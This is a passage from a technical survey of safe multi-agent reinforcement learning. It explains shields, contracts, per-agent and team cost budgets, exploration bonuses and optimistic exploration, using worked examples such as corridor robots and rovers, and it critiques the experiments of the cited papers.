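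This approach saves communication while the agents act, but the designer still has to compute the central shield first. In a later paper, *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis propose a way to learn shields for cooperative teams that observe the full state, without a given model or safety specification.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues don't use a central shield. Their main example is a line of cars in which every car must stay behind the one in front without crashing or falling too far back. An environment model drives the first car, and learning agents drive the others. A car with another one behind it can't have a shield that uses only the distance to the car ahead, although that seems the natural choice for each agent. The car behind might crash into it and bring it to a halt, and it could then no longer control that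 distance.

The solution is to start with the rearmost car, whose shield guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead. The next car's shield can then assume that its car won't be hit from behind, and it gives the same guarantee to the car in front, and so on up the line. Each shield relies only on guarantees from the cars behind it, so the reasoning isn't circular.

Local shields were much faster to compute than a central one. With three cars, two of them learning, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they cut the largest permitted distance from 200 to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. With the original limit of 200, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for every agent in a line of ten cars.

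The agents also trained in order, one after another, to keep the total of their distances low. Random driving within the shields gave an average total of 71,871, and training in order reduced it to 26,435. A single learner that chose all nine agents' actions at once, under the same shields, did only slightly better than random. With three actions per agent, it had up to 19,683 joint actions to choose from. Training in order works only if the dependencies between agents don't form a loop. Each agent also minimises its own distance, which isn't always best for the team.

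Someone must find suitable promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. A fixed order also rules out promises that depend on each other. For example, when two cars drive side by side, each can promise to stay in its lane only as long as the other doesn't push it out.

### Contracts that agents choose while learning

Adalat and colleagues allow such mutual promises by checking all of them at once. They call a set of promises, one for each agent, a contract. In the example with the passage, one possible contract has agent 2 promise always to choose 0, which frees agent 1 to choose 1. Before training, a program builds a library of safe contracts:

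1. The designer writes the team's safety rule in temporal logic and supplies a finite model that lists which states can follow each joint action. The model doesn't need probabilities.
2. The program generates candidate contracts from short formulas. It discards any contract whose promises, even if all agents keep them, don't imply the team's rule.
3. For each remaining contract, it adds to every state of the model a record of how each promise stands. W₀ is the set of all these extended states.
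4. It removes states in which an agent has already broken a promise. It also removes states in which no set of masks would keep the team inside the current set for every combination of permitted actions and every possible outcome. Removing some states can make others untenable, so the program repeats this step, going from W₀ to W₁, W₂ and so on, until nothing changes.
5. If the starting state is still in the set, the program certifies the contract and stores a mask for each agent in each remaining state.

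Each agent can now safely rely on the others' promises. From any remaining state, every combination of actions the masks permit leads to another remaining state, where all the promises still hold, so no agent can be the first to break its promise.

During training, a second learner chooses among the certified contracts. It is a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, named after slot machines. It puts one contract in force for a block of five or ten episodes, records the team's average return, and after trying every contract picks the one with the highest value of

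$$\hat\mu_C + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(1+\max\{1,\sum_{C'}N_{C'}\}\big)}{N_C}}.$$

Here μ̂_C is the average return under contract C, with recent blocks counting more, and N_C is the number of blocks spent on it, discounted in the same way. The square root is an exploration bonus for contracts that the team has rarely used recently, and β sets its size. The team thus explores different ways to divide the rule. In the passage example, it can give agent 1 priority for a few episodes and agent 2 priority for a few others, and find out which is better without trying (1,1). Every contract in the library is safe and the algorithm switches only between episodes, so a poor choice lowers the reward without breaking the safety rule.

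Adalat and colleagues point out that a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn, so the contract with the largest masks isn't always the best. In the corridor, for example, if the contract makes both robots keep right, they have nothing left to coordinate.

The experiments compared 15 algorithms in six simulated environments: trains on a single track, warehouse robots, a routing puzzle, a foraging game, a line of cars, and a game with doors and pressure plates. The algorithms included learners without safety methods, learners with multipliers, learners with ordinary shields, and two learners with contracts. Each algorithm had three runs of a million steps in each environment, except that ordinary shields were left out where they couldn't work.

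Ordinary masks, which must be safe whatever a teammate does, could enforce the chosen rule in only three environments: the trains, the foraging game and the cars. In those three, learners with contracts earned more reward than learners with ordinary masks, and almost as much as a central controller with a central shield.

The pressure-plate game shows why ordinary shields fail. Two agents have to stand on plates to hold two doors open while a third runs through to the goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the other two agents are free to step off their plates, the runner can never safely enter a doorway, so the ordinary shields in the comparison kept it out. Under the contract, the two agents promise to stay on their plates, so the runner's shield can let it through.

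These tests had only two or three learning agents in each environment. The searches certified between 1 and 390 contracts, out of as many as 12,001 candidates. Only one contract passed in the pressure-plate game, so the bandit had no choice to make. That result supports using promises, but not the method for selecting them. The contract learners took about as long to train as learners with ordinary shields, not counting the time spent building the library.

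The safety guarantee requires a finite model that captures everything relevant to the rule, and each agent must be able to work out its own mask from what it observes. Reaching the best safe reward also requires that the library contain a contract that permits the best safe policy, and that the learners find both the contract and the policy. Adalat and colleagues prove that this reward is attainable if the library contains such a contract, but not that the bandit will settle on it. A contract that permits excellent teamwork may score badly in its first few episodes, while the agents are still unskilled, and the bandit may then select it so rarely that they get little more practice with it.

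### Agents that see different things

A mask is useful only if its agent knows which situation it is in. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out that earlier shields for teams required all agents to observe the same information. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (April 2026) present a method for agents that see only their own surroundings and can't communicate.

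The designer describes which states the team may move to next, and a program turns this description into one local shield per agent. Each shield tracks all the situations that fit what its agent has seen so far. It permits only actions that are acceptable in all of them.

In their most extreme example, two agents see nothing and have to reach their targets without ending up in the same cell. A shield that used only the current observation couldn't help, because that observation never changes. Yang and Yoshida instead specify a safe sequence of positions in advance, and each local shield follows it step by step and permits the matching move. Like the lamp in the corridor, the step count is something both agents can use without seeing each other.

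They then compared two shields on random small grids. The conservative shield applies one general description to every situation, so it permits few moves and often keeps agents where they are. The permissive shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations, which leaves more actions available. The agents in this test hadn't learned anything and chose at random from whatever actions they had. On 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles, the results were:

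| Team | How far agents see | Shield | Collisions | Shield failures | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Two agents | 1 cell | Conservative | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Two agents | 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Two agents | 0 cells | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| Three agents | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Three agents | 1 cell | Conservative | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
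| Three agents | 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Three agents | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both shields enforce the same rule and prevent every collision, but two agents that see one cell reach their targets about 16 times as often with the permissive shield as with the other. With three agents, the permissive shield often fails unless the agents can see further. A shield fails when it has no action left that it can guarantee to be safe.

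On 3 × 3 grids with two agents, Q-learners trained under the conservative shield did only slightly better than agents that moved at random under it. The agents that reached their targets most often were Q-learners trained under the permissive shield and agents that trained without a shield and received the permissive one afterwards. The conservative shield also restricts agents after training, so the whole gap can't be attributed to reduced exploration.

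### Giving each agent its own cost budget

A designer can also divide a cost budget. The best-known method of this kind is MACPO, which Gu and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021). All agents share the reward, but each agent i has its own cost and its own limit:

$$J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

MACPO updates one agent at a time. The first agent looks for a small change to its policy that raises the shared reward and keeps estimated costs within their limits, while its teammates keep their old policies. The second agent does the same, but takes the first agent's new policy into account, and so on through the team. This works because the gain from a new joint action, its advantage A over the team's current policy, splits into one term per agent:

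$$A(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, a_i).$$

Each term measures what agent i's action adds, given the new actions of the agents before it. If no agent accepts a change that makes its own term negative on average, the team's reward can't fall. In theory, MACPO therefore improves or maintains the reward and meets the constraints at every round of training.

The same formula shows that MACPO, like Li and Azizan's one-at-a-time updates, can leave the corridor robots waiting. If both robots switched to keeping right, the first robot's term would be −2 and the second's would be 10. But the first robot's update counts only its own loss, so it keeps waiting.

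*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MACPO needs a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues also proposed MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses multipliers and needs less computation but doesn't guarantee that the team meets hard constraints. On simulated robots, both methods were much safer than three standard team algorithms and earned comparable rewards.

Individual budgets can exclude good joint policies for the same reason that masks do. Suppose a team of two robots may scrape the walls 0.02 times per run on average, and the designer gives each robot a budget of 0.01. Robot A has a tight bend on its route and needs 0.015 scrapes, while B needs only 0.002. The team would stay within its total, but A would exceed its own budget. An unequal split would allow this policy, but the designer would have to know about the bend.

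When a robot scrapes a wall, it is at least clear which robot caused the scrape. When two robots collide because one kept left and the other kept right, either could have prevented it. If each robot's share of the blame is the harm it could have avoided alone, each is blamed for the whole collision, so the collision is counted twice. Penalizing both robots in full can also punish one that was standing still when the other drove into it.

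*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes a case in which three robots push a shared load towards an obstacle. One robot has to push the load sideways, while the other two are right to keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty, they make conflicting corrections and deadlock.

Their method keeps one budget for the team and divides only the blame. It measures how badly the team violates the rule, for instance how deep the load goes into the obstacle, and adds a cost Δc_t whenever the violation exceeds its previous maximum in that episode. A differentiable model of the robots' movements then gives z_{i,t}, the amount by which the episode's violation would change with a small change in agent i's action at step t. Each of the N agents receives the cost

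$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}.$$

If Δc_t is 0.3 and the three sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1, the agents receive costs of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15, which still average 0.3. The multiplier λ responds to the team's total cost, so the team can use its budget in whatever way earns the most reward. An agent with little influence on a violation receives a small share of the cost, so it has little incentive to change its behavior.

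Compared with other constrained methods, SafeDiSTL completed a transport task safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often. It also improved safe completion by 11.1% in a navigation task and moved 50–68% more traffic through a simulated road network. But z_{i,t} measures only how strongly an action affects the violation, not whether the action reduces or worsens it. A robot that pushes the load hard away from the obstacle can therefore receive as much of the cost as one that pushes the load into it.

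## Rewarding agents for reaching new observations

Two robots that have learned to wait at the ends of a corridor keep waiting because a robot that moves alone earns 0 instead of 2. A designer can change this by giving each robot extra reward for observing something new. Aydeniz and colleagues propose such a bonus to restore the exploration that constraints take away. They describe a constrained team as having to learn each agent's own skills (such as navigation), the joint behaviour that solves the task, and how to satisfy the constraint, all at once. Their method, entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning (E2C), adds the bonus to MAPPO-Lagrangian, the team algorithm that enforces cost budgets with multipliers.

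### What a new observation is worth

When observations are simple, E2C rounds the sensor readings so that similar ones count as the same. An agent that makes an observation for the nth time in an episode receives a bonus of 1/n. Suppose a rover makes the observations A, A, B, A and C in five steps. Its bonuses add up to

$$1 + \tfrac12 + 1 + \tfrac13 + 1 \approx 3.83.$$

If it stays put and observes A five times, it gets only 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. The gap widens over time. In an 80-step episode, a rover that observes only A collects about 5, while one that never repeated an observation would collect 80.

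The bonus stands in for observation entropy,

$$H = -\sum_o p(o)\log p(o),$$

where p(o) is the share of steps in which the agent observes o. Entropy is highest when the agent divides its time evenly among as many observations as possible. So is the total bonus, because each return to a familiar observation adds less than the one before.

Counting helps little when an observation consists of many precise numbers, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same ones twice. For such tasks, E2C finds the distance D from the new observation to its kth nearest neighbour among the earlier observations in the episode, and gives a bonus of log(D + 1). If k is 5 and the five nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the bonus is log 1.9, or about 0.64. An agent that has stood still for more than five steps, with nothing moving around it, gets a bonus of log 1 = 0.

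Because the memory covers a single episode, the bonus doesn't fade during training. An agent can collect it again in every episode by driving the same varied route, and may keep making detours long after it has learned the task. Amato, who also worked on E2C, warns in his textbook that such bonuses can bias learning and leave a team worse off than the plain method would. He advises trying a standard algorithm first.

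### How the bonus joins the constrained update

After each episode, E2C computes every agent's bonuses and adjusts the multiplier λ. It then estimates two advantages for each action taken. A is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average, and A_C is how much more cost it brings. In simplified form, each agent changes its policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(qA,\ \text{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big) - \lambda\, q\, A_C\Big],$$

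where q is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping, with ε = 0.2, removes any gain in the reward term from raising or lowering a probability by more than 20% in one update. The published formula has a plus sign before the cost term, which would reward harm, but the definitions that lead up to it require a minus.

Novelty rewards can change the direction of the learner's gradient, although Aydeniz and colleagues say they change only its size. A remedy for waiting needs this change in direction. When its partner waits, a robot in the corridor loses 2 by moving, so the update without a bonus makes moving less likely. If the bonus for moving is 3 higher than the bonus for waiting, the same update makes moving more likely.

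While the team is over budget, a high λ can outweigh any bonus. Once the robots wait and λ has fallen to zero, the bonus still rewards each robot for setting off again, whatever its partner does. But the bonus doesn't indicate which side to keep to or increase the number of collisions the budget allows. At best, it leads the team to use its allowed collisions on situations it hasn't yet learned about.

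### One cost budget for the whole team

MAPPO-Lagrangian gives each agent its own cost and budget. Aydeniz and colleagues argue that safety in a cooperative task is a property of the whole team, since a collision between two members can make everyone fail. They therefore also test E2C with a joint cost, which depends on all agents' actions, and a single team budget.

For this case they state a limit on how much one round of updates can raise the expected cost. If the team moves from the joint policy π to a new one, π̄, then for any agent i

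$$J_C(\bar\pi) \le J_C(\pi) + L_i + \nu \sum_h D^{\max}_{KL}(\pi_h, \bar\pi_h), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma\,\max|A_C|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

L_i is the estimated change in cost if agent i alone adopts its new policy. The sum adds up how much each agent's policy has changed, measured in the state where it changed most. The idea is that a team can't become much more dangerous at once if its policies change only slightly.

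As stated, the bound can fail when a teammate changes its policy. Suppose a task has a single state, γ is 0.9, and the team incurs a cost of 1 whenever agent 2 takes a certain action, which it does half the time. The expected cost is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If agent 2 instead takes the action 51% of the time, the expected cost rises to 5.1. If agent i is agent 1, whose policy has not changed, then L_i is zero, ν is 180 and the sum is 0.0002, so the bound puts the new cost at no more than 5.036. The bound leaves out the direct effect of agent 2's change, which outweighs the correction term when the change is small. The bound would hold if only agent i changed its policy, but E2C updates all the agents after every episode.

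E2C doesn't compute the bound. It uses clipping to keep the steps small and λ to bring the cost down over time. Like other methods with multipliers, it doesn't guarantee that the team stays within its budget during training.

The choice between individual and team budgets also affects what information the agents learn from. With individual budgets, each agent has its own multiplier and estimates its costs from local information, so the estimates stay manageable regardless of team size. With a team budget, the agents share one multiplier and one cost estimate based on all their observations and actions. That estimate usually draws on better information, but is harder to learn in large teams.

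### Rovers that have to meet

The most detailed tests use simulated rovers that must observe points of interest. A point counts only if enough rovers observe it at the same time, and the number required is called the coupling factor. The team gets its reward at the end of the episode, and collisions incur costs. Aydeniz and colleagues tested teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers with coupling factors of 3 and 4, and averaged results over 10 training runs per method. Team budgets ranged from 20 to 75, and each rover's budget was an equal share of the team's.

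E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO at half the cost, though the paper shows these results only as curves, without a table of final values. The halved cost is weak evidence for the bonus, because unconstrained MAPPO has no reason to avoid collisions and a constraint alone could have halved the cost. The bonus could explain why E2C's reward didn't suffer. In the rover tasks, however, E2C also multiplies the bonus by the value of the points of interest, so its agents get information at every step about which observations matter, while plain MAPPO has to learn this from one reward at the end.

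Team budgets led to higher rewards than individual ones as the number of rovers grew, including in the hardest setting, with 10 rovers and a coupling factor of 4. One likely reason is that a rover on a crowded route can use more than an equal share of a team budget. The better-informed cost estimate or a difference in how crashes are counted could also account for the gain. If the costs follow the paper's definitions, a crash between two rovers adds 1 to each rover's individual cost but only 1 to the team's. A team budget of 20 would then allow 20 crashes between rovers, while individual budgets that add up to 20 would allow only 10.

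Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the bonus. Six rovers with individual budgets were trained with one of three algorithms: E2C, the same constrained algorithm without an entropy term, or a version that rewards random behaviour. At a coupling factor of 2 and a budget of 2, E2C earned far more reward than either alternative. The version without an entropy term had a slightly lower cost than E2C but learned little cooperation. At a coupling factor of 4 and a looser budget, both alternatives had some success, though E2C still earned more.

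Aydeniz and colleagues attribute this partial success to the looser budget. That fits the claim that tight budgets suppress learning, since the constrained teams did better on a task that requires more partners to meet. But the coupling factor and the budget changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

A fourth version, unconstrained MAPPO with the same bonus, is missing. Novelty bonuses often help when rewards are rare, with or without a constraint. If the bonus raised the reward of constrained teams much more than that of unconstrained ones, it would be offsetting harm caused by the constraint. If it raised both equally, it would be a useful addition to MAPPO for this task.

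### Agents that stood still

The remaining tests use different versions of the bonus:

| Tasks | Bonus | How E2C uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 1/n, with readings rounded to 0 or 1 | multiplied by the value of the point of interest |
| Particle tasks | log(D + 1), k = 5 | on its own |
| Locomotion | log(D + 1), k = 10 | multiplied by 0.3 and added to the task reward |

In the particle tasks, three cooperating agents move around a plane with an adversary that is also learning, and collisions are the cost. In one task, the agents and the adversary compete to reach a landmark. All the constrained methods ended up with similar rewards in this task, but E2C with a team budget needed about half as many steps as the versions without the bonus and came within its budget sooner.

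In one of the other two tasks, the agents must reach a landmark while the adversary pushes them away. In the other, they must catch an adversary that is faster than they are. E2C learned to do both while keeping safety costs low, with little difference between team and individual budgets. The constrained teams without the bonus were much less reliable. Early in training, their agents stood still to avoid collisions, and they later failed the task.

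This is the closest E2C's experiments come to the waiting corridor. Yet an agent heading for a landmark can improve the team's reward without a partner, so those agents may have stopped because their early attempts were penalized too heavily, as happened with the lone helicopter that stayed on the ground. Catching a faster opponent depends more on teamwork, so standing still in that task could be a failure to coordinate.

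According to Aydeniz and colleagues, the novelty reward was sufficient in the particle tasks without the task reward. E2C and the alternatives therefore differed in their goal as well as in how much they explored. The method works well here if moving around and seeing new things happens to bring agents to landmarks and opponents. It could do harm in a task that requires agents to hold a position.

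In each of the two locomotion tasks, two agents share control of one simulated body. Each agent controls four joints of an ant in the first task and three joints of a half-cheetah in the second. The team earns reward for running forwards and incurs costs when the ant falls over or comes too close to a wall, or when the half-cheetah comes too close to moving bombs. E2C earned more reward than the other constrained methods at a lower cost in both tasks. Aydeniz and colleagues tested only the team budget because the agents share a body.

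*Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), a shorter conference version by the same group, reports results on two of the particle tasks, again with 10 training runs per method. Both forms of E2C did better than the constrained baseline, and the form with a team budget did better than the other in one task. All the evidence for E2C so far comes from small simulations run by its developers.

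### Does randomness harm a constrained team?

Many algorithms encourage exploration by rewarding policy entropy, the randomness of an agent's choices. For one agent in one situation it is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

A policy that chooses among three actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1.10 nats, and one with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 0.39. Policy entropy and observation entropy can differ widely. A robot that always drives the same long loop has a policy entropy of zero but makes many different observations, while one that moves back and forth at random near the entrance has a high policy entropy and makes very few.

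Aydeniz and colleagues conclude that policy entropy is unsuitable under a strict budget. As with the robot on the ledge, random actions cause accidents that raise λ, and the entropy reward keeps the agents from settling on the careful behaviour that would lower λ. In the rover test with a coupling factor of 2 and a budget of 2, the version with policy entropy earned the least reward of the three, and its multipliers kept growing because it never met the budget.

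That is direct evidence, since the algorithms differed only in their entropy terms, but it is narrow. The paper lists only one weight for policy entropy, 0.001, so it is unclear whether another weight would have worked. The explanation also fits the particle results less well. Aydeniz and colleagues partly blame policy entropy for the poor results there, but agents that stand still move too little at random.

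In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Yuan and colleagues made the same diagnosis but proposed the opposite remedy. They say that cautious methods such as MACPO restrict which joint actions a team explores, so the team settles too early on a policy that is safe but far from the best. Their algorithm, WCMASAC (worst-case multi-agent soft actor-critic), rewards every agent for policy entropy throughout training. They acknowledge that this can lead an agent to break its safety limit in order to explore.

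To counter this, WCMASAC constrains the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst fraction ω of runs, rather than the average cost of all runs. If nine runs in ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average cost is 1, but the conditional value at risk for ω = 0.1 is 10. During training, a distributional safety critic estimates this value by modelling the whole spread of possible costs.

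The policy that results isn't equally random everywhere. Leaving out some details, agent i chooses an action with probability

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - \lambda\, C(s,a)}{T}\Big),$$

where Q is the action's expected return given what the partners do, C is its expected cost in bad outcomes, and the temperature T sets the weight on entropy. Actions of similar value get similar probabilities, while an action that is much worse or much more dangerous becomes extremely rare.

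This kind of randomness can free the robots in the corridor. Suppose λ has fallen to zero, both robots always wait at first, and each repeatedly adjusts to the other using this formula. At T = 0.4, each ends up moving in about 2% of runs, and they remain stuck. At T = 0.5, each first moves in 3.5% of runs. This makes moving slightly more worthwhile for the other, which then moves more often. By the eighth round, each moves in 63% of runs. They still have to agree on a side, and they sometimes collide before they do. Once both favour the right, turning left becomes so unattractive that under the formula it almost never happens.

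So policy entropy can get a team to stop waiting and still leave it with a safe final policy. The harm occurs during training, while the robots move often and haven't yet chosen a side. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the budget applies then.

### How WCMASAC performed

Liu and colleagues tested WCMASAC on six locomotion tasks in which agents share a simulated body and must run fast without exceeding a speed limit. WCMASAC earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in all six. HASAC, a maximum-entropy method without constraints, earned even more but far exceeded the cost limits. WCMASAC had lower costs than MACPO in every task but slightly higher costs than MAPPO-Lagrangian in three, which Liu and colleagues attribute to WCMASAC's greater exploration. They report that WCMASAC stayed within the limits in every task, while MAPPO-Lagrangian sometimes exceeded them in three.

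They infer better exploration from the higher rewards and faster learning, without comparing WCMASAC to a version that lacks the entropy term. They did test a version that keeps the entropy term but constrains the average cost, and it also earned higher rewards than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in all six tasks. The higher rewards therefore don't depend on the distributional critic. They may come from policy entropy, but reuse of data could explain some of the gain. WCMASAC also learns from stored past experience, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian normally learns only from its latest episodes.

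The two groups tested different dangers. A rover that acts at random near another may hit it immediately, depending on what the other rover does. In WCMASAC's tasks, the body gains speed over several steps, so a slightly random movement of one joint need not break the limit. Policy entropy is also optional in MAPPO-Lagrangian, whereas WCMASAC's whole objective is based on it. Liu and colleagues measured costs in separate test episodes, so their figures don't show how much harm the agents caused while learning.

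WCMASAC's theory also fits speed limits better than collisions. Liu and colleagues prove that the agents keep improving and meet the constraint, assuming the team's risk is a weighted sum of the risks from each agent's own action. In the corridor, the team's risk can't be written as such a sum. The two joint actions in which the robots choose opposite sides have a total cost of 2, and the two in which they match have a total cost of 0. Each robot chooses each side exactly once in both pairs, so a sum of individual risks would give both pairs the same total.

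Together, the experiments suggest that policy entropy can harm a constrained team when its members are likely to collide and the budget is tight, but they don't support a general rule against using it. A fair test would run one algorithm on both kinds of task with several entropy weights and record the costs during training.

### Exploring without giving up reward

An exploration bonus can also be too large. Son and colleagues, who warn that exploration can break up coordination a team already has, developed EFXplorer to prevent this. It reverses the usual roles of reward and exploration. The agents maximise novelty, subject to the constraint that the team's task return doesn't fall:

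$$\max_\pi \sum_i J^{\text{novelty}}_i(\pi_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) \ge J_R(\hat\pi),$$

where π̂ is a reference policy, such as the one from the previous update.

Each agent has an exploration budget z. A cost budget is a ceiling, but z is a target for the novelty an agent should collect in an episode, and the agent subtracts what it has collected as it goes. At every step, EFXplorer compares the action's task advantage A with the novelty surplus S, which is the novelty the agent still expects to collect minus what remains of its target. It then uses the smaller of the two:

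$$B = \min\{A,\ S\}.$$

If A is −0.5 and S is 0.3, the task is the bottleneck, so the agent learns only from the task reward. If A is 0.4 and S is −0.2, novelty is the bottleneck, so the agent learns from the novelty reward instead. The two rewards are never added together, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for the novelty reward.

EFXplorer updates each agent's target during training. After each batch of episodes, it selects those whose task return beat a running reference level. Among these, it finds the episode in which the team collected the most novelty, and moves each agent's target part of the way towards the novelty that agent collected in it. With a target of 2, an observed novelty of 3 and an update rate of 0.3, the new target is 2.3. If no episode beat the reference, the targets stay the same. Fixed targets worked badly in the experiments because low ones suppressed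 exploration and high ones disrupted coordination.

EFXplorer also measures novelty differently from E2C. It learns to estimate how long an agent typically takes to get from one state to another, and rewards the agent for reaching states that are far, by this estimate, from every state it has visited in the episode. It applies the estimate to the agent's own state, such as its position and speed. Versions that used the agent's observations did worse. Son and colleagues attribute this to teammates, whose changing behaviour alters what an agent sees even if the agent does nothing new. Teammates' behaviour can affect E2C's bonus in the same way.

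EFXplorer generally did better than standard team algorithms and other exploration methods in simulated combat, chases after fleeing prey, and tasks such as pushing a heavy package together. Returns are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is a fixed reference. In a battle of five marines against six, EFXplorer reached a return of 0.80 after 20 million steps and won 60% of the time, while MAPPO with a fixed-weight novelty bonus stayed near 0.30. In the package task, it reached 0.76 after 6 million steps, compared with 0.16 when its targets were fixed.

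The advantage over a fixed weight isn't always so large. In two tasks, Son and colleagues tried five settings of each method, with five training runs per setting. Both methods reached average returns of about 1. EFXplorer learned slightly faster and varied less between settings, but it took about 1.7 times as long to train as plain MAPPO.

Son and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, adapted from a safe reinforcement learning method. It carries the worst margin in an episode back through time, so a single bad step counts against everything that led to it. When this rule replaced EFXplorer's, the team learned nothing in the package task. They explain that the stricter rule treats every temporary drop in task performance as a serious violation, although new joint behaviour often requires such a drop.

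EFXplorer's constraint protects whatever coordination the team already has, even if it is poor. If both robots in the corridor wait, moving alone has a task advantage of −2, so the rule favours waiting unless a robot's novelty falls more than 2 short of its target. This is less of a problem in longer tasks, because the advantage includes future rewards and can be positive even if the next step brings a loss.

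The constraint also protects only return. EFXplorer counts collisions only as deductions from the reward, which enough progress elsewhere can offset. In one test environment, eight agents must pass through a narrow corridor from opposite ends. Each collision there reduces the reward by 1.5, and an agent earns an extra 0.5 for every step it spends at its goal. Ignoring discounting, an agent that causes one more collision but arrives four steps earlier raises the team's return, so the new policy satisfies the constraint. Son and colleagues name safety constraints as a possible extension of their method. To limit collisions directly, the designer would have to give them a separate cost and a budget.

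## Allowing some violations during training

Several methods aim for a safe final policy and accept unsafe steps during training, such as collisions in a simulator that hurt nobody.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Let π₁, …, π_K be the policies used in K successive training episodes. Safety at the end of training requires the released policy to meet the budget, J_C(π_final) ≤ d. Safety throughout training also requires J_C(π_k) ≤ d in every episode, including the earliest, when the learner has learned almost nothing. In theory, MACPO guarantees safety throughout training, but its project page, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, describes the practical algorithm as an approximation.

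A designer can also settle for a limit on the total excess cost during training. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sketches a proof of such a limit for a team trained with multipliers. In simplified notation,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \le B\sqrt{K}$$

for some constant B. (The published formula subtracts the cost from the limit, which measures violations only if costs are negative numbers.) If B is 1, the total excess is at most 100 over 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode, and at most 1,000 over a million episodes, or 0.001 per episode. The average shrinks towards zero, but the team may still incur most of the excess in its first few episodes.

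Violations during training are easiest to accept when the damage is small and reversible. A crash in a simulator wastes some computing time, and resetting two padded robots after a slow bump may take a minute. If a crash injures a person or destroys an expensive machine, a safe final policy doesn't make up for it. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives driving in mixed traffic and healthcare advice as examples of tasks where agents must collect data safely in the real world.

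A policy that is safe in a simulator may also be unsafe outside it. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent*, a documentation page for a set of simulated safety tasks, warns that a policy that does well with a simulated robot hand can still cause significant damage on a real one through excessive control.

### Exploring with optimistic estimates

ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic) is a method of this kind for a single learner. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) start from WCSAC, a method that limits the average cost of the worst runs. They observe that WCSAC can get stuck and suspect that it overestimates the cost of routes it has hardly explored.

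ORAC therefore uses two policies. The target policy is the one that the designer will release, and the exploration policy only collects data. To find out where data are scarce, ORAC trains several estimators of reward and cost, called critics, from different random starting points. Their estimates tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ where they have little. With μ for the critics' mean and σ for their spread, the exploration policy uses

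$$\hat Q_R = \mu_R + \beta_R\,\sigma_R, \qquad \hat Q_C = \mu_C - \beta_C\,\sigma_C,$$

so it assumes a high reward and a low cost wherever the critics disagree. It favours actions with a high value of

$$\hat Q_R - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat Q_C)\big).$$

The weight λ̄ is lower than the ordinary multiplier λ if the optimistic cost is within the budget and higher if it isn't.

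Suppose a robot has a budget of 5 and a multiplier of 0.8, and it has hardly tried a certain long route. One pair of critics puts the route's cost in bad runs at 4 and 8, and another pair puts its reward at 3 and 5. The mean cost is 6 with a spread of 2, and the mean reward is 4 with a spread of 1. With β_R = 3 and β_C = 2, three ways of judging the route give:

| Estimate | Reward | Cost | Weight on cost | Score |
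|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (one spread worse than the mean) | 3 | 8 | 0.8 | −3.4 |
| Mean | 4 | 6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Optimistic (ORAC) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Staying put has no reward and no cost, so it scores 0. Only the optimistic estimate sends the robot down the route. If the true cost is 4 and the true reward is 4, the new data bring the critics' estimates to these values. The route then scores 4 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.8 by the ordinary standard, and the target policy can take it. If the true cost is 12, λ̄ rises to 7.8 once the critics' estimates agree, and the robot stays away, but it has to incur the cost to learn this.

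At each step, the real algorithm shifts the target policy's action a limited distance in the direction that raises the score fastest, rather than comparing separate routes. In the experiments, this limit shrank to zero over the course of training.

### A maze with a guard

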